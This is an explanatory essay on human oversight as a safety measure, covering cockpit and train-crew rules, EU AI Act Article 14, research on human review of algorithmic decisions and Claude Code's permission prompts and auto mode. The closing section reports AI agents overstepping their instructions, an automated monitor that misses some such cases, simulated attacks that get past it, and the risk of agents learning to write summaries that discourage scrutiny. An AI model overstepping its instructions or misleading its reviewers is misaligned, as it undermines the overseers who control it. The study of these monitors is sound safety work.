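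The evidence for the change came from risk assessments and the airlines' experience. Nobody could compare the number of crashes with and without the practice, since pilots very rarely crash airliners on purpose and attackers very rarely get through an open cockpit door. The airlines' reasoning is plausible, but so is the opposite view that preventing another deliberate crash like Lubitz's is worth a few extra seconds with the door open.

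A two-person rule also works only if crews follow it. In November 2013 the captain of LAM Mozambique Flight 470 locked out his first officer and crashed the aircraft in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. Investigators found that the crew had broken the airline's procedures by leaving one person alone in the cockpit.

European rules now require airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying passengers, and to give pilots access to a support programme. These measures are meant to find or help a dangerous pilot before the flight, but they depend partly on pilots admitting to problems that could end their careers.

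### Why the US dropped a train crew rule

American freight trains usually carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who talks to dispatchers, keeps track of the cars and deals with anything unusual. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) recounts how crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Some railroads have since reduced crews to one person.

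In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Later that year, another oil train hit a derailed grain train in Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped stop the fire from spreading. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, cited both accidents in 2016 when it proposed a minimum crew of two. It admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe.

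The FRA withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that its accident data still did not show a difference. It now considered the link between the two accidents and crew size "tangential at best". The engineer at Lac-Mégantic had broken the rules, and Canadian investigators could not conclude that working alone had contributed to the accident. The FRA thought one person with a good emergency plan could have managed the same response at Casselton. It added that a crew requirement would hold back automation that could reduce human error.

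The agency also tried to stop states from setting their own minimum crew sizes, which led the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw out the withdrawal in 2021. Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote that the FRA had in effect gone from proposing a two-person minimum to imposing a one-person maximum, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*. The court held that the lack of data could not justify a nationwide policy of one-person crews either.

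### Why it adopted one in 2024

The FRA's 2024 rule requires two crew members by default. The agency gave several reasons:

- Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long.
- The rate of accidents caused by human factors had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022.
- Research on how crews work suggested that a lone engineer would have nobody to notice and correct mistakes.
- Positive Train Control, a system that brakes automatically to prevent some collisions and derailments, still had outages. The FRA also listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that it does not perform.
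- Railway workers described close calls in which a second person had helped.

The accident trend only weakly supports the rule. Most American trains already had two people on board, so most of those extra accidents presumably happened to two-person crews. Reuters links the rule to union pressure after a train with three crew members derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and spilled toxic chemicals.

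The workers' accounts are better evidence, because they describe successful rescues. One former engineer had sounded his horn and bell at a small child on the track, with no effect. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, who survived. But we can't tell from these stories how often such rescues happen, and many of the people telling them wanted to keep two-person crews. More than 98.5% of some 13,500 public comments supported the rule, but that figure is a better measure of support for the rule than of its effect on safety.

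A conductor is also useful once a train has stopped. Somebody may have to set hand brakes, tell firefighters what the cars contain or separate the train to let an ambulance through a crossing. Walking the length of a three-mile train takes about an hour. A lone engineer has to leave the cab to do it, while two people can stay in contact by radio.

The rule doesn't ban one-person crews:

| Railroad | What it must do to run a train with one person |
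|---|---|
| Small or regional, no hazardous materials | Notify the FRA and adopt safety procedures |
| Small or regional, hazardous materials, already doing so for at least two years | The same |
| Small or regional, starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Get FRA approval, based on a detailed risk assessment |
| Largest freight railroads | Get the same approval |

To get approval for a one-person crew, a railroad must show that it would be "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew, and must then report safety data every year. Small railroads that use one-person crews must also install an alerter. If the engineer stops responding, the alerter sounds an alarm and eventually stops the train. The FRA requires this automatic safeguard to cover part of the second crew member's job.

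The FRA's 2019 and 2024 decisions rested on much the same evidence and differed mainly in the burden of proof. In 2019 the agency wanted proof that a second crew member made trains safer before it would require one, while in 2024 it wanted proof that removing the second person would do no harm. EASA also places the burden on those who want to remove a pilot from airliners. This is a sensible default when an accident could kill dozens of people, but it can preserve a useless job indefinitely if nobody collects the data needed to show that removing it is safe.

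### The court challenge and Congress

Six railroads and two industry groups sued. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority held that an agency does not need "gold-standard quantitative data" before it acts, and that demanding statistical certainty would mean waiting for one-person trains to crash. Judges defer heavily to agencies in such cases. The court decided only that the FRA's reasoning was acceptable, so the ruling is not evidence that a second crew member prevents accidents.

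In her dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch objected that the FRA had reversed itself without adequately explaining why. It had not named any accident caused by having one crew member instead of two, and its main source on longer trains used data that ended in 2017, before the FRA dropped the first proposal. The FRA also put the cost of the rule at $6.6 million over ten years by leaving out the wages of second crew members, on the grounds that the largest railroads already employed them. But that estimate omits what those railroads might have saved later.

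NTU's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* also argues that one-person trains have been running safely. The engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule its predecessor wrote.

Better accident reports would help settle the argument over crew size. In 2016 the NTSB recommended that the FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab at the time of an accident, and use the data to evaluate crew-size rules. The FRA's form recorded only how many were on the train. A fair comparison would also need the number of miles run by crews of each size on similar lines.

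Congress may not wait for that. In May 2026, a House committee voted 54–11 for a rail safety amendment that includes a two-person crew mandate and had President Trump's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The IAM Union says the mandate would cover most freight trains run by the largest railroads. FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included* reports that railroads and other businesses say the whole measure would cost billions.

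The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) then approved the bill containing the amendment, the Build America 250 Act, by 62 votes to 2. The bill has since also taken in Fong's proposal to override state laws on automated trucks, so it could require two people on a freight train while stopping states from requiring even one in a truck. The evidence on safety doesn't explain that difference. Politics may explain it, since Bloomberg Law reports that Trump was seeking union support for the midterm elections. The large railroads also already run trains on their main lines with two people, so a mandate would preserve current practice, whereas truck developers are counting on removing the driver.

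### Metros with nobody on board

Some passenger trains run without staff on board. Kobe and Lille opened driverless lines in the early 1980s, and by 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. Serious accidents on them have been rare. But in Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire sent a driverless train the wrong way into the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A driver would probably have noticed at once and braked.

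People have caused accidents on these lines too. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an employee was driving an empty train by hand on an automated line when it collided head-on with a driverless train full of passengers. The collision injured more than 200 people.

This record shows that a railway can run without anyone on board if its builders remove most of the situations that would require a person. Metro trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, with no road crossings. They are short and monitored from a control room, and staff can usually reach a stopped train quickly. Freight trains, by contrast, may cross open country far from help.

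Many automated lines also have platform doors, which stop people from falling or jumping onto the track. A train that enters a station at 60 km/h and brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared needs more than 100 metres to stop, so even an alert driver often could not save someone who fell just in front of it. The doors create a smaller risk of trapping people. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after getting caught at a platform door on a line built for driverless trains.

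Paris converted Line 1 of its metro, which dates from 1900, to driverless running, providing something close to a before-and-after test. But the same project added platform doors, so a fall in accidents could be due to the doors rather than the removal of drivers.

The mining company Rio Tinto is a closer comparison for freight. It runs iron-ore trains about 2.4 kilometres long through remote Western Australia with nobody on board. The line has road crossings, but few people live near it, and Rio Tinto controls the trains, the track and the cargo. An American railroad that applied to run trains with one-person crews would have to show that it could manage blocked crossings and chemical spills in a town.

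## Human oversight duties in AI law

Rules for airliners and trains mostly set how many people must be on board, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what people must be able to do with a machine. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. Such a system often produces a score or a recommendation, so its overseer seldom has to act within two seconds, as a safety driver may, but has the harder task of judging whether the output is correct.

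### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Legislators therefore meant oversight to be one safeguard among several.

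Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 contains the main demands. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults
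- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Someone who is merely present does not meet the requirements on this list. Knight Capital's staff would not have met them, because their monitoring tool could neither trace nor stop the faulty orders.

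The list describes abilities but sets no standard of performance, such as a time limit for responding or a share of errors that an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that compliance tests will be complex.

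The clause on automation bias is especially weak, since it requires only awareness of the bias, and earlier experiments found that training and instructions did not prevent it. The clause is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a machine requires knowing what the right decision would have been. In hiring, that depends partly on what counts as fair, and the provider and the overseer may disagree. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

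Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. Checking separately makes shared mistakes less likely, but the same blurred photograph could still mislead both checkers, and as many as 20% of false matches could then get through.

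EU or national legislators can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

### The deployer's duties and the new dates

An AI system's provider can supply a good stop button, but the deployer chooses who operates it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments didn't change this wording. "Support" could include enough time for each case, though the article doesn't specify this.

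Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before introducing such a system at work. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to record how often overseers intervene or how often those interventions are right.

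No company has to comply with either article yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has already published a guideline on how to carry out Article 14.

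### "Meaningful" involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The AI Act makes human oversight an extra duty for the company, whereas under Article 22, involving a human reviewer can take a decision outside the restriction. This gives companies a reason to appoint a reviewer who never changes the system's decisions.

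Regulators noticed this loophole. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from European data-protection authorities that oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner similarly warned that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it.

Green found that none of the policies that used the term "meaningful" defined it precisely, but that they suggested three conditions. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's advice.

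Frequent agreement with an algorithm can be a bad test of whether anyone is really reviewing its decisions, though some guidance also treats it as a sign that nobody is. Suppose a system gets 99 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overturns ten of them to show independence. At most one of those changes can correct an error, and at least nine create new ones. Override rates are as ambiguous as disengagement counts for test cars, so a regulator needs to know whether the overrides were correct.

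### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned two controversial American uses of risk scores, in criminal justice and child welfare.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
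| Insist on human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

He then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. They accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning are a popular remedy, but in several experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

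American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. The racial gap supports his view, but the higher detention rate alone is less clear evidence of harm, because a judge may properly consider things that the score leaves out.

Green's second finding is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. Officials and the public accept a doubtful algorithm because they believe a person will catch its mistakes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, on condition that they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score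 that never changes a sentence cannot improve sentencing.

The human reviewer can also take the blame for a system's mistake. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen the system.

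The chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96%. At that rate, 96 of every 100 matches are false. An excellent checker who wrongly accepted only 5% of those would still pass about five, more than the four true matches. No realistic amount of human review makes such a system safe to rely on for arrests, which strongly supports Green's view that officials should fix a bad algorithm or stop using it.

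### Institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable before they adopt it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate the algorithm became. For other uses, how far people are involved would depend on how reliable the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs discretion, people alone would decide. In mixed cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless research showed that it helped.

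The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Researchers would test how well people and the algorithm work together, first with volunteers and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring this after launch. None of the policies in Green's survey required such a test before deployment. The agency would then publish its case for using the algorithm and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get city council approval for surveillance technology.

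Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm. One objection is that existing human procedures, which may be slow or biased, could survive because nobody has to justify them. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still change its existing procedures. Public approval can also fail, since a council can approve a popular system that works badly. Green admits that good public participation is still an unsolved problem.

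### The case that oversight can work

Others think oversight can work if organisations design and test it properly. Gaube and colleagues agree that it fails easily and that some systems may be beyond human oversight. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding goal is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting wrong outputs is harder, and the hardest goal is synergy, in which person and machine together do better than either would alone.

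Their main proposal is to spread oversight over several people who look at different things. They give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects its report on one patient, a system designer checks whether its accuracy declines over many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the tool retrained. Someone who studies weeks of results can find a pattern of unfairness that no single case would reveal.

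Part of the disagreement with Green is therefore about words. He uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction, so some of what Gaube and colleagues count as human oversight is closer to what he calls institutional oversight. Green and Gaube and colleagues still disagree about how much a law should depend on the individual reviewer, but both want evidence that the reviewer reduces harm.

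*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is gloomier about current practice, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people lose skill and concentration by doing it. It nevertheless offers remedies:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.
- Managers plant known errors, and give a reviewer who misses them a break, other work or retraining.
- Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
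- Nobody reviews output whose approval would benefit them.

Planted errors look most useful for enforcing a law like Article 14, because they directly measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes. They also make mistakes more common, which should help reviewers notice the real ones. But they must resemble real errors, or the reviewer will learn to spot them. The paper also suggests tracking whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same, but acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

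These are mostly proposals, and neither paper tests its full scheme, but some parts have experimental support. For example, Green cites studies in which people used algorithms better after making their own preliminary decision.

### What happens when people review AI decisions

In a study for the European Commission's research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professional reviewers. In 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money.

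The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from the fair AI, and some had advice from the generic AI. The researchers warned the generic AI's users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

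Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias in favour of women but not the one in favour of Germans. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, so human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the AI.

But these reviewers often overrode the AI. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. The overriding probably reduced the effect of the generic AI's bias compared with letting it decide alone, but it also reduced the benefit of good advice. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following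 either AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those without one.

The experiment rewarded people for choosing applicants who performed well, whether or not the choice was fair, which gave them a reason to accept discriminatory advice. Real employers may create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether they had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and moving from individual checks to oversight of the whole system.

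In other hiring studies, people followed AI recommendations much more often. Norton (2026) reports that recruiters follow biased AI recommendations 90% of the time. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. When candidates are equally qualified, their files give a reviewer little reason to suspect the AI in any one case. One change the team tried reduced the bias by 13%.

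Results vary so much between experiments that averages are useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updated the work in October with many more results, including studies of generative AI.

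| Comparison | 2024 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI together, against humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human and AI together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision-making tasks, which most legal oversight duties concern. They also found that the combination did better when the human outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed the human. As AI improves, more reviewers will be checking systems that outperform them.

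Human review may still be useful. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The averages also don't account for how serious each error is, and a reviewer who introduces a few small errors may be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

Reviewers have also caught mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of neglect and abuse to investigate, by predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The county trains its staff, and anyone who overrides the score has to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. Staff may also have had information about a family that the algorithm lacked. Green considers this an exception, but it shows that his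 first finding does not always hold.

### When AI agents ask for approval

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending data. Developers have often made agents ask the user before taking risky steps. The user then has to supervise the agent as well as do their own work, and may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

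Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But about 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check.

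| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated check alone. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate did not fall.

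This resembles a planted-error test and is among the best evidence in any field on what a human check adds. It probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers weren't risking their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business users who adopt the automated mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. Still, only an enormous bias towards a favourable result could explain a gap between 14% and 89%.

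Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

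Automated checks also miss things. An early version of Anthropic's check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The company called the automated mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It has since strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo's simulated attacks got past the check 12% of the time at first and 7% after the changes.

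People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks for a decision that needs their judgement. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends saving people's attention for consequential steps and letting them review related changes together once the changes are finished. It also warns against training agents on approvals from tired users, because the agents could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

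Article 14 would allow this division of labour in a high-risk system. Except for biometric matches, it doesn't require a person to approve each output, but people must be able to understand, override and stop the system effectively. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when a change could seriously affect live systems. The company's August figures don't show how well users judge the few cases that reach them, or whether they pay closer attention now that the agent asks less often.
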